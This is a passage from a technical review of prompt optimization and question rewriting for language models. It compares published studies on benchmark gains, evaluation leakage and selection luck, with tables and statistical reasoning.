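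Many optimizers need thousands of calls to the target model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, limited each search to 250 and designed a method for this limit, called BudgetAPO. It first runs the baseline prompt on 16 examples and calculates σ, the standard deviation of their scores. It then chooses the number of examples on which to compare prompts:

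s = (σ/0.10)², rounded and kept between 10 and 30.

The method tests each prompt on enough examples to bring the standard error down to about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, the standard deviation (σ) averaged 0.48, so each prompt needs 23 examples. After the first 16 calls and 23 more to score the baseline prompt, 211 of the 250 calls remain. Each round tests two new prompts on the same 23 examples, which uses 46 calls, so there are enough for four rounds.

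None of the seven benchmarks is a standard classification or mathematics task. SuperGPQA is the closest, because each question has one correct option. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." GLM-5 did the rewriting, and each of the three runs used 200 test questions.

| Target model | Baseline | GEPA | BudgetAPO | Gain from BudgetAPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.0% | 61.8% | 60.5% | −0.5 |
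| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 52.0% | 51.7% | 56.3% | +4.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 29.0% | 29.5% | 38.7% | +9.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 35.0% | 33.8% | 33.2% | −1.8 |
| Average | 42.6% | 42.4% | 45.3% | +2.7 |

GEPA's results in this table mostly show random variation. In 86% of its runs across all seven benchmarks, it ran out of budget and returned the baseline prompt, because its first validation pass alone needs 300 calls on most of the benchmarks.

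The largest gain, for Nemotron, should be read with some caution. With the baseline prompt, this 120-billion-parameter model scored lower than an 8-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the form or length of its answers was part of the problem. The baseline prompt was also only five words long and did not mention the task, so a rewriter had plenty to add. BudgetAPO raised the average score across all seven benchmarks from 59.0% to 63.5%, with the largest gains in multi-hop questions and instruction following.

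### A study that rewrote the inputs

In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) kept the instructions fixed and had a model rewrite each input. On classification, average accuracy across the nine language-understanding tasks in GLUE rose by 1.16 points for Llama 7B, from about 57.9% to 59.0%, and by 0.6 points for a Flan-Alpaca model, from about 56.4% to 57.1%. Most GLUE tasks have only two or three labels, so neither model was far above guessing.

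More seriously, the rewriter in the sentiment task was asked to "enhance" the "positive emotional tendency" of positive sentences and to do the opposite for negative ones. Choosing between these requests requires knowing the label that the classifier is meant to predict. If the test sentences were rewritten the same way, the rewriting revealed the correct label. The small average gains are therefore weak evidence that rewriting inputs helps classification.

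### School mathematics near the ceiling

GSM8K was a hard test for the models of 2023 but is now *saturated*, meaning that scores are so high that little room for improvement remains. In Gong and Wen's experiments, average accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith started near 97%.

Saturation also makes a loss more likely. Let p be the accuracy under the baseline prompt, r the proportion of wrong answers that a rewrite corrects, and b the proportion of right answers that it spoils. Then

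accuracy gain = r(1 − p) − bp.

At 97% accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, about 1,279 answers are right and 40 are wrong. If a rewritten prompt makes 2% of the right answers wrong, it loses 26 of them and must correct 26 of the 40 wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. In general, at accuracy p, the share of wrong answers corrected (r) must be p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers lost (b). This ratio is 1 at 50% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 32 at 97%.

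The highest achievable accuracy may be below 100%, because some reference answers are wrong. In their classification tests, Cui and colleagues found 162 questions, 4.6% of the test data, on which three optimizers gave the same label in every run and it was scored as wrong. They checked these questions by hand and found clear annotation errors in most of them. A prompt could gain accuracy on the mislabeled questions only by leading the model to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

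Some of the remaining gains on GSM8K come from how the answer is formatted rather than from better calculation. *Optimization before Evaluation* gives an example in which the model correctly answered 91 but mentioned the number 10 later in the same sentence. The scoring program took the last number and marked the answer wrong. The optimized prompt included an instruction to put the final answer prominently at the end, and the program then marked the answer correct.

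GPT-4o-mini scored 54.5% on elementary mathematics in Krazius and colleagues' experiments, but the prompt required it to give only the letter of the correct option, so the low score may not mean that the model finds the problems hard. The meta-prompt required the rewriter to preserve the output format, so the rewriter could not simply add a request for written working. This probably ruled out the most useful change, since step-by-step reasoning has raised the accuracy of similar models on school mathematics by more than 50 points.

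### Chen's audit of prompt optimizers

Harder problems leave more room for a better prompt to raise accuracy. Chen included two sets of them in an audit, published in November 2026, that measured how much the complex parts of an optimizer add to a simple generate-and-select loop. AIME-2025 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, and LiveBench-Math is part of a benchmark designed to limit the chance that models saw the questions in training.

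The first experiment compared StablePrompt with a generate-and-select version that omits its reinforcement learning. Gemma 1.1 7B was both rewriter and target model.

| Tasks | With reinforcement learning | Generate and select |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE and SuperGLUE (six classification tasks) | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| BIG-Bench classification | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| BIG-Bench text generation | 63.0% | 60.7% |
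| Inferring instructions from examples | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| MMLU | 55.9% | 54.1% |

On classification, reinforcement learning made no measurable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the GLUE and SuperGLUE difference runs from 2.3 points in favour of generate and select to 2.0 points in favour of reinforcement learning. A run cost $1.93 without reinforcement learning and $5.96 with it. Reinforcement learning did better on the other three groups, although generate and select reached 48.6% at inferring instructions when Chen ran it for 100 rounds through the training data instead of 30.

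In Chen's experiment, the two methods were about equally good at classification, but Chen gives no score for an unrewritten prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method raises accuracy. Both methods also look somewhat better than they are, because each score is the best test result among five final prompts, averaged over three runs.

The second experiment does include a baseline. Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1-mini each served as both rewriter and target model on six benchmarks, two of them mathematical. The costs below are averages across all six benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini and include the cost of the final test.

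| Method | AIME-2025, Qwen3-8B | AIME-2025, GPT-4.1-mini | LiveBench-Math, Qwen3-8B | LiveBench-Math, GPT-4.1-mini | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 47.3% | 40.0% | 65.0% | 55.8% | $0.43 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0% | 46.7% | 67.5% | 57.3% | $10.84 |
| GEPA | 59.3% | 48.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% | $11.34 |
| GEPA with merging | 62.7% | 46.7% | 66.3% | 61.1% | $9.63 |
| Generate and select | 55.3% | 48.0% | 65.1% | 59.5% | $7.70 |

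Every method scored above the baseline in all four columns. GEPA gained 12.0 and 8.0 points on AIME-2025 and 5.6 and 8.4 points on LiveBench-Math. Generate and select matched GEPA on AIME-2025 with GPT-4.1-mini, using 320 runs instead of 1,839, but gained almost nothing on LiveBench-Math with Qwen3-8B.

GEPA and the simpler generate-and-select method both raised GPT-4.1-mini's average across all six benchmarks from 50.2% to 61.1%. GEPA scored higher on LiveBench-Math and HotpotQA, while generate-and-select scored higher on instruction following, fact verification and privacy protection. Generate-and-select also wrote much shorter prompts. Its AIME-2025 prompt had 227 tokens, compared with 1,330 for GEPA's. On the privacy task, GEPA's prompt was over four times as long but scored 90.1% to the shorter prompt's 94.1%.

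### How firm are the gains on competition problems?

Most of these scores come from a single optimization run, and Chen warns that they do not establish a reliable ranking. AIME-2025 also has only 30 problems, so a gain of 12 points amounts to fewer than four more correct answers.

Choosing a prompt on so few problems is also risky. Chen's generate-and-select search used 15 validation problems for AIME-2025. With GPT-4.1-mini, the chosen prompt scored 80.0% on those problems but 48.0% on the test. With Qwen3-8B, the test score depended on which 15 problems were used. The first 15 in the file led to a prompt that scored 73.3% in validation and 46.0% on the test, slightly below the baseline. A random 15 led to one that scored 55.3% on the test. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the number of runs raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

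Mitra and Mahmud also tested GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME-2025, where accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.0% with the rewritten prompt. Three answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The rewrite had gained 6.2 points in validation, after a search that used 90 problems from earlier years. Their baseline score was higher than any that Chen obtained with this model, even after optimization. Chen's baseline was 13 points lower than theirs, a larger difference than GEPA's gain of 8 points, so part of that gain may only make up for a weak starting prompt or less favourable settings.

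*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* used a stronger baseline, a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its gains on AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, were roughly 2 to 5 points with GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers ran each optimizer once per dataset but tested the resulting prompt several times, which reduces the effect of random variation between answers. Gains of this size seem more realistic for small models that already write out their working. The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics and have less to gain on such problems.

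### Gains and losses by task and model

The table gives changes in percentage points. A range covers searches with different amounts of labelled data or, for SuperGPQA, different target models.

| Task | Target model | Change | Test questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification and multiple choice** | | | | |
| Logical fallacies | GPT-4o-mini | −3.0 to −0.5 | 200 | Krazius and colleagues |
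| Fact checking | GPT-4o-mini | −1.0 to +1.0 | 200 | Krazius and colleagues |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini | −2.5 to −0.5 | 200 | Krazius and colleagues |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | −2.0 | 49 | Mitra and Mahmud |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +2.0 | 49 | Mitra and Mahmud |
| Eight tasks, with examples added | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +5.3 | About 500 each | Cui and colleagues |
| Eight tasks, with examples added | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +8.3 | About 500 each | Cui and colleagues |
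| Eight tasks, with examples added | Gemma 3 27B | +1.2 | About 500 each | Cui and colleagues |
| GLUE, inputs rewritten | Llama 7B | +1.2 | Nine tasks | Zhou and colleagues |
| GLUE, inputs rewritten | Flan-Alpaca | +0.6 | Nine tasks | Zhou and colleagues |
| SuperGPQA | Five models | −1.8 to +9.7 | 200 | Liu and colleagues |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | +8.4 | 1,319 | Yang and colleagues |
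| GSM8K | text-bison | +4.1 | 1,319 | Yang and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 70B | −11.4 | 1,319 | *Revisiting OPRO* |
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | −3.0 to +1.5 | 200 | Krazius and colleagues |
| AIME-2025, GEPA | Qwen3-8B | +12.0 | 30 | Chen |
| AIME-2025, GEPA | GPT-4.1-mini | +8.0 | 30 | Chen |
| AIME-2025 | GPT-4.1 Mini | −3.3 | 30 | Mitra and Mahmud |
| LiveBench-Math, GEPA | Qwen3-8B | +5.6 | Not stated | Chen |
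| LiveBench-Math, GEPA | GPT-4.1-mini | +8.4 | Not stated | Chen |

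## Does it help to rewrite each question instead?

Most of the methods so far improve the task prompt. *Question-level rewriting* leaves the task prompt unchanged and restates each question before the target model answers it. A developer can test a task prompt on labelled examples and then reuse it thousands of times, but a restated question is used only once, usually with no correct answer to test it with.

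In the running example, the rewriter would restate each review. "Slow to boil, but I would buy it again" might become "The customer is satisfied with the kettle despite a minor fault." The restated review is easier to classify, but it replaces the customer's words with an interpretation, and that interpretation suggests the wrong label under the staff's star-rating rule.

Rewriting each question has some promise because answers depend on wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B was equally accurate with the original wording and with a majority vote over all the wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. Rewording at random doesn't help, though. On GSM8K, every model's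 average accuracy over all the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy with the original wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that very few models did better on paraphrased questions.

### PRoMPTed

One early method, *Rephrase and Respond* (2023), simply tells a model to "rephrase and expand" the question before answering. Srivastava, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Instances Need More Care*, gave the rewriter more to work with. Their method, PRoMPTed, shows it a trial answer:

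1. The target model answers the original prompt.
2. The rewriter reads the prompt and the answer, explains what might be wrong, and writes a new prompt for this question.
3. The target model answers the new prompt.
4. The process repeats until the rewriter accepts the answer or leaves the prompt unchanged, with a limit of three rounds.

The rewriter also sees 16 examples of successful rewrites, but not the correct answer to the current question. In one GSM8K problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which "increased the value of the house by 150%". GPT-4 first applied the 150% to the total of $130,000. The rewrite made clear that the percentage refers to the purchase price, so the house is worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000.

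With GPT-4 in both roles, the average score on 13 datasets was 57.5% with the plain prompt, 70.2% with "Let's think step by step" and 76.4% with PRoMPTed. The 6-point advantage over step-by-step prompting varied widely by dataset. PRoMPTed scored more than 30 points higher on both extracting cybersecurity terms and handling harmful requests, but 32 points lower on joining the last letters of words. On the other ten datasets, it scored about 4.7 points higher on average.

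The loss on the last-letters task came from bad checking. For "Ulises Derek Adrianna Eugene", the rewriter accepted "skeene" when the correct answer was "skae". Checking may also account for some of the gains, since PRoMPTed gives the target model another attempt when the rewriter detects an error. Performance fell by 3 to 4% when the rewriter was not shown the trial answer.

### A study of reformulated problems

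In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied wording separately from checking. They gave the rewriter only the problem, then used the same step-by-step prompt for every version with eight target models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main experiment used 1,064 problems from eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming.

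A rewrite was *legal* if it met four conditions:

- It kept the facts, quantities and assumptions.
- It kept the constraints and the goal.
- It kept the same correct answers and answer format.
- It did not reveal the answer or any intermediate result that requires solving the problem.

A program and GPT-4o screened the rewrites, and people checked a sample. Two annotators agreed on the legality of 95% of 240 rewrites.

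The rewrites were of three kinds. *Decomposition* lists intermediate goals. *Typed reformulation* recasts the problem as a different kind of task, such as planning or verification. *Concept reduction* removes the story, at three levels ranging from light trimming to symbols. Mean accuracy on the original problems was 56.0%.

| Family | Versions per problem | Best version | Best version or original |
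|---|---|---|---|
| Concept reduction | 3 | 68.6% | 73.0% |
| Decomposition | 1 | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| Typed reformulation | 1 or more | 63.4% | 73.5% |

"Best version" means a problem counts as solved if any version in the family led to the right answer. Concept reduction therefore had three chances at each problem, while decomposition had one. Decomposition's 60.5%, a gain of 4.5 points, is thus the only figure in that column that a user could expect from rewriting every problem.

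The last column shows that at least one of the two versions, original or decomposed, led to the right answer on 68.2% of problems. Decomposing every question therefore corrected the answers to 12.2% of all problems (68.2 − 56.0) and spoiled the answers to 7.7% (68.2 − 60.5). A little over a quarter of the wrong answers became right, and about one in seven right answers became wrong. If the starting accuracy were 80%, decomposition would lower accuracy at these same rates.

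### Why 83.6% is not a method's score

Mean accuracy is 69.6% if each target model uses the family that gives it the highest "best version" score. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an *oracle* score of 83.6%, which counts a problem as solved if the original or any rewrite from any family led to the right answer. Choosing perfectly among all the versions would therefore add 14 points, but this requires knowing which answer is correct, so 83.6% is an upper bound on what selection could achieve with these rewrites.

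More versions also mean more chances of a lucky guess. If a model answers a yes/no question at random, at least one of its six answers to the original and five rewrites is right with probability 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gain came only from extra attempts, using GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of the original problems. When a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the model solved 54.8% with six attempts at the original, 60.3% with the original plus five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original plus a fixed set of rewrites from the three families. The structured rewrites evidently do more than provide extra attempts, at least for this model, but free paraphrases alone produce about half of the gain over 43.7%.

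All these figures come from choosing a version and scoring it on the same problems, except the figure for decomposition, which had no versions to choose between. A fairer test used another 1,064 problems from the same benchmarks. GPT-4o chose which problems to rewrite and how, without access to the answers. In the guided version, it had information on which family of rewrites had worked best for each type of problem in the main experiment. For example, decomposition had worked best for search problems and for problems that involve choosing among options, while typed reformulation had lowered accuracy on both types by about 24 points. A filter rejected poor rewrites. The random version used the same filter and rewrote a similar number of problems.

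| How rewrites were chosen | Problems rewritten | Accuracy on all problems | Change on rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0% | 61.7% | – |
| Blind | 19.5% | 60.0% | −5.6 points |
| Random, with filter | 18.1% | 61.4% | +0.8 points |
| Guided, with filter | 18.7% | 63.8% | +11.0 points |

The guided method gained about 2 points overall, compared with 27.6 for the oracle. Most of that gain came from logic problems, where it gained 3.0 points. It gained 0.5 points in mathematics and almost nothing in programming. Zhang and colleagues report that blind rewriting made 13.0% of originally correct answers wrong, while guided rewriting did so for only 1.3%.

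The blind results are not fully consistent. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.7 points overall, but only 1.0 point on the fifth of problems that changed, which would lower its overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The guided results are consistent, so the evidence that careful selection gives a small gain is stronger than the evidence for how much accuracy blind rewriting loses.

### When to leave a question alone

The guided method needs labelled problems to learn from. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels because it checks whether the target model's own answers agree. The model answers a question twice, and if the answers match, the method accepts them. If they differ, the model answers twice more. If the new pair matches, the method takes the majority answer of the four. Otherwise, the model rewrites the question and answers the new version.

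The table shows what happened when Qwen3-8B rewrote mathematics questions from both ends of this range.

| Benchmark | First pair agrees: original | First pair agrees: rewritten | Both pairs disagree: original | Both pairs disagree: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.2% | 93.4% | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Gaokao (English) | 87.3% | 85.8% | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% | 61.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

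Rewriting sharply raised accuracy on questions the model answered inconsistently and slightly lowered it on questions the model answered consistently. Extra attempts explain little of the gain, since majority voting reached only 39.7% accuracy on the inconsistent MATH-500 questions. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful, because the published accuracies and group sizes imply about 85% accuracy for the whole method on MATH-500, while the paper reports 92.8%. The method also never tries a rewrite when the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

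Some evaluations cannot detect whether rewriting turns correct answers into wrong ones. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) rephrased only the questions that a model had answered wrongly, and added the newly correct answers to its score. This raised a Llama 8B model's score on GSM8K from 75.4% to 83.3%. The score could not fall, because the questions it had answered correctly were not rephrased. Anyone using the method on new questions would first have to know which answers were wrong.

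If a model is allowed to decline questions, its accuracy can also rise even as it gives more wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase factual questions before answering them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far less often.

The effect also depends on the kind of rewrite. In *Rewrite What Matters*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics in 11 languages. Translating every question into English raised accuracy in Russian from 72.0% to 84.4% but lowered it in Telugu from 37.6% to 33.2%. A rewriter trained to choose among translation, reorganization and clarification averaged 73.9%, compared with 68.7% for translation and 65.2% for the original questions. In document search, *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewrites that kept all technical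 terms harmed 23.6% of queries about finance, while rewrites that expanded freely harmed 42.4%.

### Information or wording?

A rewriter can also add facts that make a vague question clearer. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) paired each question with a background passage like one a search system might retrieve. A language model then removed whatever gave away the answer, leaving text they called *answer-free context*. The rewriter used this text to add background and unstated assumptions to the question, and 19 target models answered the rewritten version without seeing the passage.

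Accuracy with the rewritten questions was on average 13.0 points higher than with the original questions and 13.5 points higher than with the original questions plus the passage, so adding the passage alone brought no average benefit. This suggests that wording matters more than information, but the result varied by dataset. On part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.2%. Across the models, however, rewritten questions had no consistent advantage over the original questions with the passage, either on that part of the exam or on four datasets built from recent documents.

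A more serious problem with the comparison is that the rewriter's meta-prompt included the correct answer, along with an instruction not to reveal it. The question "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" was rewritten to ask which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in. Neither the original question nor the answer-free passage mentions the spectrum, so this hint probably came from the answer. A judge model discarded rewrites that gave away more than the original, but it kept this one.

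The 13-point gain therefore combines the effects of clearer wording, background facts and hints about the answer. A real system wouldn't have the answer to a user's question, so it might gain much less. When Majurski and Matuszek asked the target models to rewrite the question and answer it in the same response, the gain disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering need separate steps, but the gain may also have disappeared because a model being tested could not be given the correct answer. Testing a separate rewriter that never sees the answer would show which explanation is right.

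### Changed problems and extra calls

A rewriter can also change the problem by accident. Of the PRoMPTed errors that Srivastava and colleagues analyzed, 53% involved details missing from the rewrite and 22% involved unnecessary constraints. One rewrite reduced a patient's specific symptoms to "some breath shortness issues". Mistral 7B, when used as the rewriter, changed "Yes/No" to "True/False" in 19 of 250 questions, and the scoring program marked the answers wrong.

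In their meta-prompt, Lin and colleagues asked for shorter questions that kept the important numbers. One problem gave membership numbers for a football club and a table tennis club, and the task was to find the probability that a football player belonged to both. The rewrite dropped every number, and the target model made some up.

The opposite risk is that the rewriter solves the problem. When rewriting a question about the combined age of five penguins, PRoMPTed's rewriter worked out the answer, 41, in its explanation. It left the answer out of the new prompt, but a rewriter that includes such results makes the target model look better than it is. Qi and colleagues told their rewriter not to solve the problem, but in training they rewarded it only for whether the target model answered correctly.

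Every new question also needs at least one more model call. On competition mathematics, PRoMPTed used an average of 14,431 input tokens per question, compared with 81 for step-by-step prompting, mostly because the rewriter's input includes 16 examples each time. Lin and colleagues limit the extra calls by rewriting only after repeated disagreement, but even an easy question takes two calls. Restating every review would at least double the shop's calls, and its model may already be right most of the time on this task.

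## Why does the same method help on one task and fail on another?

In Chen's audit, GEPA with merging raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 40.3% to 61.3% but lowered it on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 38.6% to 29.1%. Such differences may arise because the baseline prompt already brings out nearly everything the model can do on a task, because the search picks its winning prompt by chance, or because that prompt contains rules that suit only a few questions or a single model.

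### The coin-flip study

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran each of six optimizers three times on each of four tasks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. The optimizers were APE, OPRO, EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder, a DSPy-style method and PROSE, which splits a prompt into role, task, constraints, examples and format, and can change one part at a time. Each run used 20 training questions and 100 test questions. Of the 72 runs, 49% ended with a prompt that scored below the unoptimized one.

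The failures were unevenly spread across the four tasks. On HelpSteer2, a collection of requests to an assistant, all six optimizers beat the unoptimized prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. HelpSteer2 accounts for 18 of the 72 runs. If nearly all of those succeeded, then nearly all of the 35 failures came from the other 54 runs, which would have failed about 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion applies the 49% failure rate (the "coin flip") to the three unsuccessful tasks, but that is the rate for all four tasks together.

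We would also expect a rate near 50% if the new prompts were no better or worse than the old one and chance decided each comparison. The 18 runs on a task share one unoptimized prompt, so a lucky or unlucky score for that prompt would affect all of them.

The scores may not measure accuracy, because HelpSteer2 requests and the one-sentence news summaries of XSum, another of the tasks, have no single correct answer. Zhang and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in a separate experiment on pairs of prompts, but they do not say how they scored the 72 runs. If a judge scored these too, part of the gain on HelpSteer2 could reflect the judge's preference for a certain style of presentation. The abstract published with the machine-learning conference ICML gives the same figures as the original version from April 2026.

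HelpSteer2 was no longer easy to improve on when the target model was Amazon's Nova Lite. The unoptimized prompt scored 70.7. Promptbreeder raised this to 72.8, but the other five optimizers lowered it to between 69.1 and 70.0. Across all four tasks, there were 24 combinations of optimizer and task. The optimized prompt's average score was lower than the unoptimized prompt's in 14 of them, higher in seven and equal in three. PROSE, which also penalizes prompts for unstable results and bad failures, did not beat the unoptimized prompt on any of the four tasks.

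In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested another possible cause of failure. In a system with two model calls, the best prompt for one call might depend on the prompt for the other, in which case improving them one at a time would not work. They combined ten prompts for one call with ten for the other and compared all 100 pairs, using 18,000 evaluations in total. They found no significant interaction in any test (every p-value was above 0.52), so a developer could improve each prompt separately, at least in these systems.

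### A format the model can produce but does not use

Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimization helps only when a task rewards an output format or structure that the model can produce but does not use by default. The optimizer can then improve many answers by finding one simple instruction to add. If the model already uses the right format, or can't produce it, rewording the prompt has little effect.

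They propose a ten-minute *headroom test* to predict whether a search is worth running. To apply the same idea, the shop could write a few very different prompts, such as one with a strict output format and one that defines the labels, and run each on some labelled reviews. If one clearly beats the baseline prompt, a search may find an even better prompt.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* defines headroom as

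H = s_max − s_base,

where s_base is the score with the baseline prompt and s_max is the best score that any prompt could achieve with the same model and scoring. Nobody can try every prompt, so s_max is unknown. A better prompt proves that there is some headroom, while a handful of failed attempts only makes it less likely.

An experiment in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) fits Zhang and colleagues' account well. A small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters had to call a taxi-booking function whenever a user asked for transport. At first, it did so for 1 of 20 requests and set an alarm for most of the others. MAGE, a version of GEPA with a memory of earlier tasks and a different way of selecting prompts, then optimized the prompt, and the model booked the taxi for 95% of requests on average. The model could already call the function but needed to be told when. Singh does not mention a separate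 test set, so the 95% may be somewhat optimistic, but the rise from 5% is too large to be luck.

However, "only" is too strong, because on TREC, for example, the baseline prompt lacked a labelling convention, not a format. Zhang and colleagues also developed this account after seeing the results, and it rests mainly on one successful task, HelpSteer2. More of the evidence fits a broader account, in which rewriting helps when the baseline prompt lacks something that the rewriter can discover and the model can use.

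A change of model can also leave no room for improvement, even on the same task. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after every model update.

### The luckiest of a hundred prompts

A search can report a large gain even when there is no headroom at all. Suppose an optimizer tries 100 prompts on 20 questions, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If every answer is independent, a given prompt gets all 20 right with probability

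0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115,

or a little over 1%. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0115)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69.

Each prompt has a 0.069 probability of getting at least 19 of the 20 questions right, so the chance that at least one of the 100 prompts does is over 99.9%. On average, the best-scoring prompt's measured accuracy is about 98%, which is 18 points above its true accuracy of 80%. That apparent gain is all luck and disappears on new questions. With 200 questions instead of 20, the best-scoring prompt would score about 87%.

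In practice, prompts for the same task tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores differ less and the luckiest one stands out less. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* gives an approximate formula that allows for this:

expected gain from luck ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of validation questions and k the number of prompts compared. The standard deviation σ describes how much the difference between two prompts' scores varies from question to question, and it is small if the prompts mostly agree. The formula is only a rough guide and gives values that are too high when k is small.

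The study applied it to two optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that goes before each question, and accepts an edit only if the validation score rises. All gains in the table are in points. GEPA's scores combine correctness with format and completion, while SkillOpt's are F1 on HotpotQA and exact match on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

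| Optimizer and task | n | k | Expected from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | +6.0 | +0.4 |

Only one validation gain was larger than expected from luck, and it was also the only one that largely carried over to the test. But a large validation gain doesn't guarantee a gain on the test. With Qwen3.8-27B as the target model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points in validation on HotpotQA but lost 3.2 points on the test.

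SkillOpt's 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA with DeepSeek came from one accepted edit, which added an instruction to include qualifiers and attached phrases in answers. The answers became longer and matched the short reference answers less well. A rule like this could easily look harmless on 100 validation questions.

### How much do validation scores overstate the gain?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much validation scores overstated accuracy on other questions. Small Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions, producing four new versions in each round, and the best version replaced the current one if its validation score was higher. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 other questions. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on those questions when the validation set had 16 questions, and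 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

They also ran GEPA on TREC, GSM8K and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories), with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model. These are the gains with 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

| Task | Gain in validation | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
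| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

The same optimizer produced a large real gain on one task, almost none on another and a slight loss on the third, where the model already scored 95%. In validation, the optimizer appeared to succeed on all three.

The starting prompt mattered as much as the task. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts, the reported further gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In their other experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. Once the obvious omissions have been fixed, most changes make a prompt worse, and a small validation set can't reliably identify the few that help.

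Hu and Tang tested two stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, and neither beat accepting the one with the highest score. The first rule required a statistically significant improvement. The second chose the best prompt on half of the validation questions and confirmed it on the other half. On TREC, the significance test lost 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected useful changes along with harmful ones.

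Trying several prompts can also produce real improvements. On the Web of Lies puzzles, *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared accepting every rewrite with accepting only those that did better in validation. Validation made no significant difference with one new prompt per step but clearly helped with five. This suggests that most of the benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from rejecting bad ones. Many of the study's other experiments showed no benefit from validation.

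A separate check can at least correct overstatement in the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the search had not used. This removed the average overstatement, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### Rules that fit only the training questions

Unlike selection by luck, which makes an ordinary prompt look good, *overfitting* changes the prompt itself. The rewriter adds rules that correct particular training questions but are useless or harmful elsewhere. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object-counting task. The instruction "List each item in the input one by one before producing the final count" applies to every question, whereas a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables applies to very few.

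They describe the problem with a measure of inefficiency,

I(p) = L(p) × (1 − s̄(p)),

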